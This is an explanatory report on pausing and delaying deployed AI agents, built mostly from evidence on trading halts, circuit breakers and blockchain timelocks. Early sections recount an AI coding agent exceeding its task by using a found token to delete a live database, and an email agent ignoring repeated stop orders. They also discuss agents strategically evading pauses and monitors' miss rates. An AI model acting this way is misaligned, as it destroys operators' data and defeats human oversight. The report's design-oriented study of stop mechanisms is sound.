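# Pause and delay mechanisms for deployed AI agents: evidence from trading halts, timelocks and guardian keys

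## What pauses and delays do, and why finance offers evidence about them

Pause and delay mechanisms let people interrupt an AI agent while it is running, or make it wait before it acts. An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that carries out the model's requests through tools, accounts and online services. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. Operators need these mechanisms because agents act fast and sometimes wrongly. But anyone who can trigger, block or forge a stop has power over the system, and may do as much harm as the fault the stop is meant to guard against. Stock exchanges and blockchain finance have dealt with this problem for years, and their records include successes, failures and abuse.

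A case from April 2026 shows how little time an operator may have to stop an agent. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. According to PocketOS's founder, whose account Information Age reported, the agent met a credential mismatch in a test environment and responded by deleting the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read the command, understand it and step in. The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old, though Railway later recovered the recent data.

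Railway, the hosting company, already had a suitable safeguard, but it did not cover the route the agent used. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. The same command took effect immediately when sent through the API, the interface that other programs use. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and called the API directly. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both routes.

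### Pause, delay, veto and shutdown

Railway's window is a delay, which is a wait between the decision to act and the act, during which someone can cancel the act. A pause temporarily stops some or all of an agent's activity, which may later resume. With a veto, a person or program refuses one proposed action and the agent carries on with everything else. After a permanent shutdown, the activity does not resume.

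These tools differ most in what happens when nobody does anything. A delayed action goes ahead unless someone stops it, so the 48 hours protect only a customer who notices the deletion in time. When a veto takes the form of an approval prompt, the action goes ahead only if someone approves it. A pause lasts until someone lifts it or a set period runs out. A delay also slows every action it covers, including harmless ones, while a pause causes almost no disruption until something triggers it.

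In practice, the approval prompt is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the prompts they see, and warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. The software vendor Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, about 14%. Their catch rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands.

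Every pause has a trigger, the condition or command that starts it, and a scope, which is how much it stops. It also needs a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm and people can inspect or restart it. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database, for example, may leave two broken copies instead of one good one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large groups of agents, calls for procedures for safe resumption as well as the power to interrupt, since some interruptions will turn out to have been unwarranted.

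### Why a stop need not persuade the model

A language model on its own produces only text. Some of that text requests actions, such as running a command, opening a page or sending a message. A request has no effect in the world until the surrounding program executes it, using whatever passwords and permissions the program holds. The program then returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request.

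An operator can therefore intervene in the conversation or in the program. If the operator types "stop" in the conversation, the model receives the word as one more piece of text among thousands. In the program, the operator can block the execution of requests, revoke the program's credentials or shut it down.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, first tried to stop an AI agent called OpenClaw by messaging it. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The inbox was so large that the program condensed the earlier conversation to save space, and the instruction was lost. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue typed three orders to stop, the last in capitals, but the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail (exchange reproduced in Willison, 2026). The deletions ended only after Yue ran to the computer and "killed all the processes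 on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. This worked because no program was left to act on anything the model wrote.

Some products have this control built in. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual setting in which the program stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. The program controls which of the model's proposed actions run.

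As the PocketOS case illustrates, stopping a program stops only the activity that passes through it. If the agent has started a process on another machine, passed work to a second agent or placed an order that another company will fulfil, that work continues. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) treats this as a central difficulty with agents, because many parties share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

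### The same tools in finance

A stock exchange matches buyers' and sellers' orders under common rules. In a trading halt, the exchange temporarily stops matching orders, in one stock or in all of them. Many halts come from a circuit breaker, a rule that stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without an official having to make a judgement. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) models the American rule for large single stocks. In the model, the price may not leave a band of 5% around its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

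A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company can quietly alter it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money according to its code. If the code has a flaw, an attacker can use it to take the money, and there is no bank to help recover it. The people who run such a system often decide on changes by token vote, in which holders of the project's digital tokens usually have votes in proportion to how many they own.

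Votes are slow, so projects add other controls. A keyholder is a person or body whose cryptographic key or other credential can change, pause or restart the system. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of keyholders sign, for example three of five. A timelock is software that delays an approved change for a set time, so that users can examine it and withdraw their money if they dislike it. A guardian is a small group, or a single key, that can trigger a pause without a full vote.

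### False stops and missed stops

A stop can go wrong in two ways. A false stop is a pause when nothing was wrong. A missed stop is harmful activity that no pause interrupted in time, because nobody noticed, nobody acted or the mechanism failed. Perez illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator. At a Massachusetts station in February 2026, a man was caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him, until an employee stopped the escalator. He later died. Pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the steps halt under them.

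Lowering one error usually raises the other, and the reason is simple. Suppose a monitor gives each action a suspicion score and blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold *t*. Some harmless actions look suspicious and some harmful ones look ordinary, so the two groups overlap. Raising *t* releases harmless actions that the monitor would have blocked, and it also releases some harmful ones. If *F(t)* is the share of harmless actions blocked, *M(t)* the share of harmful actions missed and *p* the share of all actions that are harmful, then the expected cost per action is

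(1 − *p*) × *F(t)* × (cost of a false stop) + *p* × *M(t)* × (cost of a missed stop).

Moving the threshold trades one term for the other. Only better information, which pulls the two groups of scores apart, can shrink both.

The blog gu-log (2026) relays figures for Anthropic's classifier that show the trade-off between wrongful blocks and misses. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real requests and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With the full system, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. That rise amounts to only about five actions, but misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle out data.

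Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare harm is. Suppose ten requests in 10,000 are harmful. At the first-stage rates, the monitor would catch about nine of the ten and make some 850 false stops. At the full-system rates, it would catch about eight and make 40. Catching one more harmful request would therefore mean roughly 800 more interruptions, which may be reasonable to prevent the loss of a database but excessive to prevent a misfiled document. That many interruptions could also lead people to switch the monitor off.

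The trade-off is not always so severe. In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena loosened the threshold for an automatic halt from three to five standard deviations of normal price movement. In a calm hour with 400 trading agents running on one of the models they tested, the average number of false halts fell from 0.6 to 0.2. The looser threshold gave slightly weaker protection in a crash.

### Four measures

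Error rates alone do not settle which design is best. Four measures serve for the comparisons that follow.

Speed is the time from the first harmful act until the activity stops, including the time spent noticing and deciding. Ending the processes on Yue's computer presumably took only a moment, but typing and then running to it took minutes.

Disruption is how much harmless activity a stop interrupts, and for how long. It depends heavily on the stop's scope. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), which draws on 705 blockchain exploits, distinguishes five levels of scope: a whole network, one asset, one application, one function within an application, and one account. Freezing only a thief's account doesn't interrupt anyone else's activity, but someone must first identify the account.

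Exposure to attack covers the ways an outsider, or the agent itself, could trigger, block or forge a stop. In a multisig that requires *m* of *n* keyholders to sign, an attacker must steal *m* keys to forge a command and disable *n* − *m* + 1 keyholders to block one. If three of five must sign, both numbers are three. If any one of five can act alone, an attacker needs only one stolen key to forge a stop but must disable all five keyholders to block one. For a given *n*, raising *m* therefore makes a stop harder to forge but easier to block.

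Concentration of power depends on how few people can stop or restart the system and whether anyone can overrule them. Elem and Talmon treat it as a constant drawback, because even an unused emergency power may reduce users' trust in a system that advertises fixed rules. Sharing the power among more people slows the response, since ten thousand voters cannot act as quickly as one person with a key.

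### How far the comparison with finance holds

Finance most closely resembles the deployment of AI agents where automated actors move faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. The fall briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars, according to Wang and Saxena. Exchanges have had to design halts for events that may be over before people can meet to decide on a response, and operators of AI agents must do the same.

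Finance and AI agents also both involve actions that are hard to reverse. A completed blockchain transfer generally can't be undone, and neither can an email that an agent has sent or a password it has published. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway kept separate copies offsite. Delays are useful in both fields because, when no one has prepared a way to reverse an action, any harm has to be prevented before the action happens.

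Failures are also linked, because traders who watch the same prices sell together, and agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake together. Wang and Saxena point out that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs with shared models and news feeds, so one shock reaches many agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues extend the comparison with markets by proposing circuit breakers for whole economies of agents, with responses that range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Their proposal has not been tested.

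The comparison with finance is weaker when it comes to what triggers a pause. A share has a public price that a rule can refer to. Many harms from agents, such as reading a file they should not have read or giving a customer false advice, have no such number. Tomašev and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, but these measure unusual activity, and the deletion at PocketOS was a single ordinary command. Evidence about where to set a price threshold is therefore little help in deciding what to measure when there is no price.

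A capable agent might try to get round a pause, if only because the pause prevents it from finishing its task. A market has no task to finish and so no such reason to evade a halt, although individual traders may rush to sell before one, which is a serious problem in itself. Perez regards the possibility of strategic resistance by agents as what is really new about them, and tests of how models behave when someone tries to shut them down give some evidence of how likely it is. Financial records cannot show how well a pause mechanism would withstand such resistance, although attacks by human thieves on blockchain systems are a closer comparison than anything on a stock exchange.

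Finally, a market has many traders with opposed interests. A halt that helps one trader can hurt another, so exchanges need rules that everyone knows beforehand, and they need to explain any departures from them. An AI agent may have only one operator, who can switch it off on a hunch without owing anyone an explanation. For that operator, it hardly matters that one party holds all the power to stop the agent.

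It matters a great deal at the provider level, because a provider, the company that supplies the model an agent runs on, can stop the agents of thousands of operators at once. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access did not return until July 1.

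## Market-wide trading halts and selling ahead of the threshold

A market-wide halt stops trading in every share at once, so it interrupts harmless trading along with panic selling. Traders can see a halt coming because the index levels that trigger it are public. Economists have argued since the late 1980s over whether traders who expect a halt sell sooner and so help to cause it. Operators of AI agents may face a similar problem, since an agent that expects to be cut off at a limit has a reason to act faster.

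### The American rule

The American rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with its closing level on the previous day. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. If the index falls 7% between 9:30 am and 3:25 pm, exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes. If the fall reaches 13% before 3:25 pm, they halt trading for another 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. After a close of 7,000, for example, the thresholds would be 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600.

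The 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, so an index that hovers around 7% does not halt the market repeatedly. The 3:25 pm cutoff leaves at least 20 minutes of trading after any 15-minute halt, since the market closes at 4 pm.

The rule goes back to the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in a day. Exchanges adopted market-wide halts the following year. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, as saying that regulators wanted to "let everybody take a deep breath" and gather information before trading again.

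The thresholds have since moved in both directions, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), a post by the American stock exchange IEX. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 7.2%, crossing both thresholds then in force, and the consensus afterwards was that the halt had been needless. Exchanges widened the first threshold to 10%. In the flash crash of 2010, the Dow fell 9.2% without triggering a halt, and the consensus was that one would have helped. The first threshold was then lowered to 7%, and the S&P 500 replaced the Dow as the index used. Each change was meant to correct the latest error and was based on a single event. Chen says that regulators have designed such rules largely by "intuition and trial and error".

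### The case for halting a market

The main argument for a halt is that fast-moving prices can keep buyers out of the market during a crash. A fund that thinks a share is worth $100 would normally buy it at $90. But when prices are moving fast, that quote may already be out of date, and the fund can't tell what price it will pay or how many other buyers are still watching, so it waits. If enough buyers wait, sellers can't find anyone to buy, and the price falls further than any news would justify.

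The economists Greenwald and Stein built formal models of this argument around 1990, and *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) summarises them. A halt lets orders collect before anyone trades, so buyers can judge the demand before they commit. The argument works best when prices fall because of a sudden burst of selling orders. If they fall because of bad news about companies' value, a halt only postpones the lower price that traders would have reached anyway.

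*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some crashes to bank runs. A depositor who trusts the bank may still withdraw money for fear that others will withdraw first, and a shareholder may sell for the same reason. According to the paper, trading halts are the standard tool against such runs in shares, but researchers still understand them poorly.

### Why traders may sell before a halt

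The magnet effect is the tendency of a price to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. Sifat and Mohamad credit Subrahmanyam with the first formal model of it, in 1994. A trader who has to sell a large holding by the end of the day would ordinarily spread the sales over several hours to avoid pushing the price down. If a halt looks likely, waiting becomes risky, so the trader sells now. Others in the same position do the same, and their combined selling carries the price to the threshold, even if none of them has panicked or learned anything new about the shares.

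*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result in a different way. It compares the same model market with and without a halt rule. Investors in the model trade continuously, partly to share risk and partly to speculate. The rule changes their behaviour because a halt locks them into whatever they hold. An investor who has put $100 of their own money and $100 of borrowed money into shares can limit their losses in an open market by selling as prices fall. If trading stops and prices reopen 30% lower, that investor loses $60 of their own $100 before they can sell anything. Investors therefore want to hold fewer shares as a halt gets closer, and the price must fall until others are willing to buy what they sell.

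A simplified equation helps to explain why volatility, the size of price swings, rises near the threshold. (Chen and colleagues solve a much fuller model.) Let *V* be the price that a share would have without a halt rule, *P* its actual price and *T* the threshold. Let *h* be the discount that investors demand for the risk of being locked in, which grows as *P* approaches *T*. Then

*P* = *V* − *h*(*P* − *T*).

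Suppose that, at some point in a decline, each dollar the price moves closer to the threshold adds 50 cents to the discount. Bad news worth $1 lowers the price by $1. That brings the threshold $1 closer, which lowers the price by another 50 cents. Those 50 cents lower it by another 25 cents, and so on, until the price has fallen by $2. If each dollar adds *k* dollars to the discount, where *k* is less than one, the total fall is 1/(1 − *k*) dollars. *k* is larger nearer the threshold, so the same news moves the price more and the threshold is easier to hit.

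In the full model, the rule also lowers prices overall. As the market falls towards the threshold, trading volume jumps and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. According to Chen and colleagues, a halt leaves investors worse off when they trade mainly to share risk, because it blocks useful trades, but it can do good when they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

The economists tested the model on transactions from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, whose price closely follows the index. They measured how trading changed with the market's distance from the nearest threshold. Volatility and volume rose as the market approached the threshold, and the rise in volatility accelerated close to it. Actual halts are very rare, so it helps that this method can use days when the market moved towards a halt without reaching one. But large falls tend to come with high volatility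 under any rules, so some of the rise would probably have appeared without a threshold.

Both arguments apply to any actor, human or not, that can see the threshold, loses something when the halt comes and can act before it does. An AI agent with an unfinished task and a known spending limit could fit that description. One possible remedy is to change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, which presents a second model that predicts a magnet effect, finds that a halt tied to a level of volatility does less harm than one tied to a price. Chen likewise advises regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not to rely on the price level alone. The equivalent for an agent would be to stop it on signs of malfunction, such as a string of failed commands, as well as on a running total of its spending.

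### China, January 2016

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide trading halt rule at the start of January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices in 2015. A 5% fall in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day.

The rule took effect on January 4. That day the index fell 5%, which paused trading, and soon after trading resumed its loss reached 7% and the market closed early. On January 7 the same sequence ended trading within half an hour of the opening. The authorities then suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

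The small gap between the thresholds probably made matters worse. When trading resumed after the first pause, the index was only two percentage points from a closure that would last until the next morning. Chen and colleagues' reasoning implies that investors who feared being locked in had more reason to sell at once than before the first pause, because the next halt would be much longer. The American rule leaves six points between its first two thresholds, and South Korea's leaves seven, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Both countries also have a second temporary halt before the closure.

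| Market | First halt | Second halt | Closure for the day | Gap after the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% | 6 points |
| South Korea | 8%, 20 minutes | 15%, 20 minutes | 20% | 7 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | none | 7% | 2 points |

The first threshold was also low for such a volatile market. Chen argues that a country with a volatile stock market should set higher thresholds than the United States does. In such a market, a low threshold starts to affect trading and cause price swings after only modest news.

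*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied trading on the two days, including how the effects spread between two classes of Chinese shares, A-shares and B-shares. It found that the halts failed to steady the market, made prices slower to adjust to news, and increased volatility and speculation. This is the most convincing real example of a magnet effect, but it covers only two days in a market that was already falling. Nobody knows how far prices would have dropped on those days without the rule.

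### The four American halts of March 2020

The American rule halted trading on one day between 1988 and early 2020. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it halted trading four times in ten days, each time at the 7% threshold.

The first halt, on March 9, came late because the official index included old prices, according to IEX's second-by-second account. The index uses each share's latest sale price, or the previous day's closing price if the share has not yet traded that day. Shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange open electronically, and all of them had traded within two seconds. The New York Stock Exchange opens its shares partly by hand, and three seconds into the day only 200 of its 369 companies in the index had traded. The index was therefore down only 5.6%, although a fund that tracks it had been down more than 7% since about 9:10 am. The index crossed the threshold at 9:34:13. IEX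 calculates that with current prices for every share, the halt would have come at 9:30:01.

People therefore kept trading for more than four minutes after the market had passed its limit. An operator could make the same mistake with an AI agent by tying its pause to a log or billing total that updates late.

IEX found that the halt was otherwise orderly, both when trading stopped and when it restarted, and that many automated traders seemed ready for an event that had not happened in more than twenty years. It was less sure that the halt needed to last 15 minutes, because computers don't need that long to prepare for a reopening. A few sudden mass cancellations of orders looked like human decisions, but IEX could not tell from its data whether people had used the time well.

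*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper from the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry group for stock exchanges, examined all four halts. It compared conditions before and after each halt, using detailed trade and quote records for shares ranked just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, returns steadied after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices carried more information. Traders also tended to hold back from aggressive trading right before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. However, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

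Chen, by contrast, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold that same month, and concluded that the market "probably would have been fine" without the halts. If so, these were false stops, although the fall in prices was real.

### Why the findings conflict

The two groups of researchers measured different things. Chen and colleagues followed volatility and volume in one futures contract over several years, at every distance from the threshold. The Federation's researchers looked at how aggressively people traded individual shares in the moments before four halts. Both could be right, because traders might sell faster while the index slides from −3% to −6% and then hold off once they expect trading to stop at any moment. On March 9, most of the fall happened before the market opened, so the researchers had only four minutes of regular trading in which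 to see whether traders rushed or held back.

The Federation's before-and-after comparison also doesn't establish that halts calm the market, since a market that has just fallen 7% may well be calmer 15 minutes later without one. The Federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, which is another reason to want confirmation from researchers with less at stake.

It is hard to confirm that the prospect of a market-wide halt causes selling ahead of the threshold. A clean test would need two similar markets that receive the same news, one with a halt and one without, but a market-wide halt stops every share and leaves no comparison group. The Federation's researchers found no significant difference between shares just inside the S&P 500 and those just outside it. Because exchanges had halted both groups, this result is evidence about index membership and provides little evidence about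 halts.

Days on which the index fell 6% without triggering a halt are also a poor comparison, because traders knew about the threshold and may have sold early, which would have affected prices even though trading never stopped. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret too, because countries with fragile markets may be the ones that adopt strict rules. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and also some of the largest losses. Sifat and Mohamad surveyed three decades of research and describe the evidence on the magnet effect as inconsistent. Most of the studies they found deal with individual shares or futures, because market-wide halts are so rare.

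*Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) examines automatic halts in E-mini futures that came immediately after economic news. It doesn't need an untouched group because it compares the price change across each halt with the change implied by other observable prices. The futures price usually moved further than the news warranted. This counts against halts, but only where the case for them was already weak, since new information had moved the price and traders needed to respond to it.

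American regulators made a decision before researchers had settled the question. At the SEC's request, the exchanges studied the four halts with advisers from large trading and investment firms and submitted the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A year later, the SEC made the pilot rule permanent.

### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea has since had many more market-wide halts. On November 6, 2026, the Korea Exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes at 9:03 am, after its main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8%. It was the exchange's tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

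South Korea also has a milder stop, called a sidecar, that triggers earlier. When futures on the largest KOSPI shares move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares together, for five minutes. The suspension applies only to orders in the direction the market is moving, and individual investors can trade as usual. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) reports that the exchange had used the KOSPI sidecar 49 times by late September, compared with 26 times in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

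The sidecar did not prevent the full halts. On July 28 the KOSPI opened 5.26% down and triggered a sidecar, then kept falling until it was down more than 8% and all trading stopped. The same happened on July 29. Critics quoted in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) say that investors rush to place orders before the suspension begins, and that other orders build up during it and flood in afterwards. The economist Shin Se-don replies that the market had overheated and some correction was bound to come. The July falls fit both accounts, because either hurried selling or very bad news could push the index through one threshold and on to the next. The United States abandoned its own sidecars in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with pricing.

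A quick recovery is just as hard to interpret. On October 15 the exchange halted its second market, the KOSDAQ, which closed more than 7% down. By the next afternoon the index was up 5.27%, a rise fast enough to trigger a buy-side sidecar (The Korea Times, *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase*, 2026). Some of the selling had evidently gone too far. The halt may have rightly interrupted a panic, or traders may have sold in a hurry because they saw the halt coming.

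The Korean record clearly shows that the number of stops depends heavily on ordinary volatility. An 8% fall will almost never happen in a market that typically moves 1% in a day, because it is eight times a normal move. If the typical move is 3%, the same fall is less than three times normal, and a rule written for emergencies starts to interrupt trading on ordinary bad days. Im describes the Korean market as the world's most volatile earlier in 2026, yet the sidecar thresholds date from 2001.

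The American market fell less than the Korean one during the same sell-off in technology shares. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed 3.59% down on November 20, 2026, about halfway to its first threshold. Japan's Nikkei index fell about 5%, like the KOSPI, but a fall of that size does not by itself stop the Tokyo market, because the exchange relies on daily limits in yen for each share. A fixed limit on an AI agent's activity carries the same risk as the Korean threshold. If the agent's normal workload grows, a limit that once caught only emergencies will begin to stop routine work.

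## Short pauses, single-stock halts and the reopening of trading

Exchanges also use short halts that last seconds or minutes and cover a single stock or contract. These interrupt fewer harmless trades than market-wide halts do, and they more closely resemble pausing one AI agent among many. But the rest of the market keeps moving, which can cause problems both during the pause and when trading restarts.

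### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

The E-mini, the futures contract that follows the S&P 500, stopped trading for five seconds at the bottom of the 2010 flash crash. Thirteen minutes earlier, at 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length a joint report that describes the sale, written by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume usually rises in a panic, so such a program sells faster as conditions get worse. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1%, and orders waiting to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day.

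The exchange's executive chairman described the last second to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Several traders sold at once and took the price from just under 1,070 points to 1,062. That set off a stop order, an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. It sold 150 contracts and pushed the price to 1,058.25, which set off a second stop order that pushed it to 1,056. The exchange had a safeguard against such chains, which pauses trading for five seconds if stop orders would carry the E-mini's price past a 6-point limit.

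During the pause, the exchange matched no orders, but traders could still enter, change or cancel them. The exchange refused only new market orders, which accept any price. Buyers could therefore return while no one could enter new orders to sell at any price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to reconsider anything, but long for a trading program that reacts in milliseconds. Buyers didn't need longer, because there was no company news to study. The market lacked waiting orders. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders had made the shortage worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could reach them. A pause removes the advantage of being first, because every order has to wait. The researchers recommend wider use of short pauses, each followed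 by a coordinated reopening.

The pause may, however, get too much credit. By Duffy's own account, several firms had started buying and had absorbed the last sales when the price reached 1,056. The exchange also had an interest in praising its own safeguard. The best evidence for the pause comes from the share market, which had no equivalent. Many share prices kept falling after the E-mini had turned, and between 2:40 and 3:00 pm traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. But many of those shares had fewer buyers to begin with, and might have recovered more slowly anyway.

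A New York Stock Exchange rule that slowed trading in individual shares during sharp moves may have done harm that day, because the exchange's competitors did not follow it. Duffy told Congress that orders went to other electronic markets with fewer buyers, which deepened the fall in some shares.

### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

In June 2010 the SEC approved a first set of halts for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule, under which every American exchange stopped trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This kept competing exchanges from carrying on trading, but the halt came only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could halt a share.

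A replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, began operating in April 2013. It blocks trades at extreme prices and pauses a share only if the pressure lasts. The system takes the average price over the preceding five minutes, called the reference price, and sets a band around it, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains. If *R* is the reference price and *w* the permitted movement, trades may take place only between

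*R* × (1 − *w*) and *R* × (1 + *w*).

The permitted movement is 5% for the largest shares and generally 10% for smaller ones. Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, so the band runs from $38 to $42. A fund sends an order to sell 50,000 shares at any price, which fills every buy order down to $38. Under the new rule, the rest of the order waits at $38, whereas under the 2010 rule it could have gone through at $35 or $20. The share is now in a "limit state", and trading pauses for five minutes unless buyers take the remaining shares within 15 seconds.

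The share reopens through an auction. The exchange collects orders without executing them, then finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. If buyers want 30,000 shares at $37 and sellers offer 50,000, only 30,000 can trade. If both sides want to trade 45,000 at $36, the exchange reopens the share at $36 and fills all those orders together.

Because the reference price moves, the band stops fast falls but not slow ones. Suppose the same share loses 40 cents every minute. After 20 minutes it has fallen 20%, from $40 to $32, but its five-minute average is $33, so it is only 3% below the reference price and still inside the band. A steady fall would have to run at roughly 2% a minute to reach the edge of a 5% band. A moving reference price suits a rule against sudden breakdowns, since a slow fall gives buyers time to respond. It would suit an AI agent less well, because an agent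 that leaks a few more records each hour than the hour before would never look unusual against its own recent average. Its operator would also need a fixed limit.

### False stops and the choice of baseline

The 15-second wait prevents many false stops. More than 90% of limit states end in less than five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the system permanent. If trading paused as soon as a price touched the band, each of these would have led to a five-minute halt. The wait does little harm because the band already prevents trades at prices outside it. An operator could copy this by holding an agent's suspicious request for a few seconds while a second check runs, and pausing the agent only if the request fails that check.

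Many early false stops came from a bad reference price. At the start of the day there are no recent trades to average, so if a share opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. That midpoint could be far from any sensible price. With a buyer at $20 and a seller at $50, the midpoint is $35, and a 10% band runs from $31.50 to $38.50. A share worth $48 would hit the band on its first normal trade. The SEC notes that most halts happened in securities that had no trade in the opening auction. The exchanges changed the method in July 2016, and the number of pauses dropped significantly.

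Other unnecessary halts occurred because the band narrowed suddenly at 9:45. The system doubled the band's width for the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most. When the band narrowed, some prices that had been inside it were at its edge, and trading paused although nothing in the market had changed. In 2019 the SEC let the exchanges use the narrower band from the opening. The exchanges' data suggested that this could quadruple the number of limit states and pauses in shares during those 15 minutes, but they expected traders to adapt. The SEC asked for a later study of whether traders had adapted.

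The system's benefits are harder to measure. SEC economists found that it reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the 2010 halts, although the result depended partly on their method. The exchanges found that they had to cancel fewer mistaken trades. Another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller stocks, and the SEC suspects the faulty opening prices were the cause. Most of this work compares different years, in which markets behaved differently for many other reasons. Sifat and Mohamad read the academic research on trading halts of all kinds as mixed, leaning slightly against them.

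### August 24, 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down had its hardest early test on August 24, 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after share prices had been falling around the world. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35 am, and was back above its opening price by 9:40, according to an SEC research note reproduced in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The system halted trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

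A fund of this kind holds a basket of shares. Professional traders normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. If the basket is worth $50 and the fund costs $49, they buy the fund, sell the shares in the basket and keep the difference. Their buying pushes the fund's price back up. To do this, they have to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade the shares in it.

On August 24 they often could do neither with confidence. The New York Stock Exchange's partly manual opening was slow, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Some of those shares were trading on other exchanges, but without the large opening auction that usually establishes a reliable price. If four of a fund's ten equal holdings have not opened, and each could be anywhere from unchanged to 20% down, the fund's value is uncertain by 8%. A careful trader will offer 8% less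 for the fund or stay out of the market, while people who own it can still sell. The SEC's chair said afterwards that some products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

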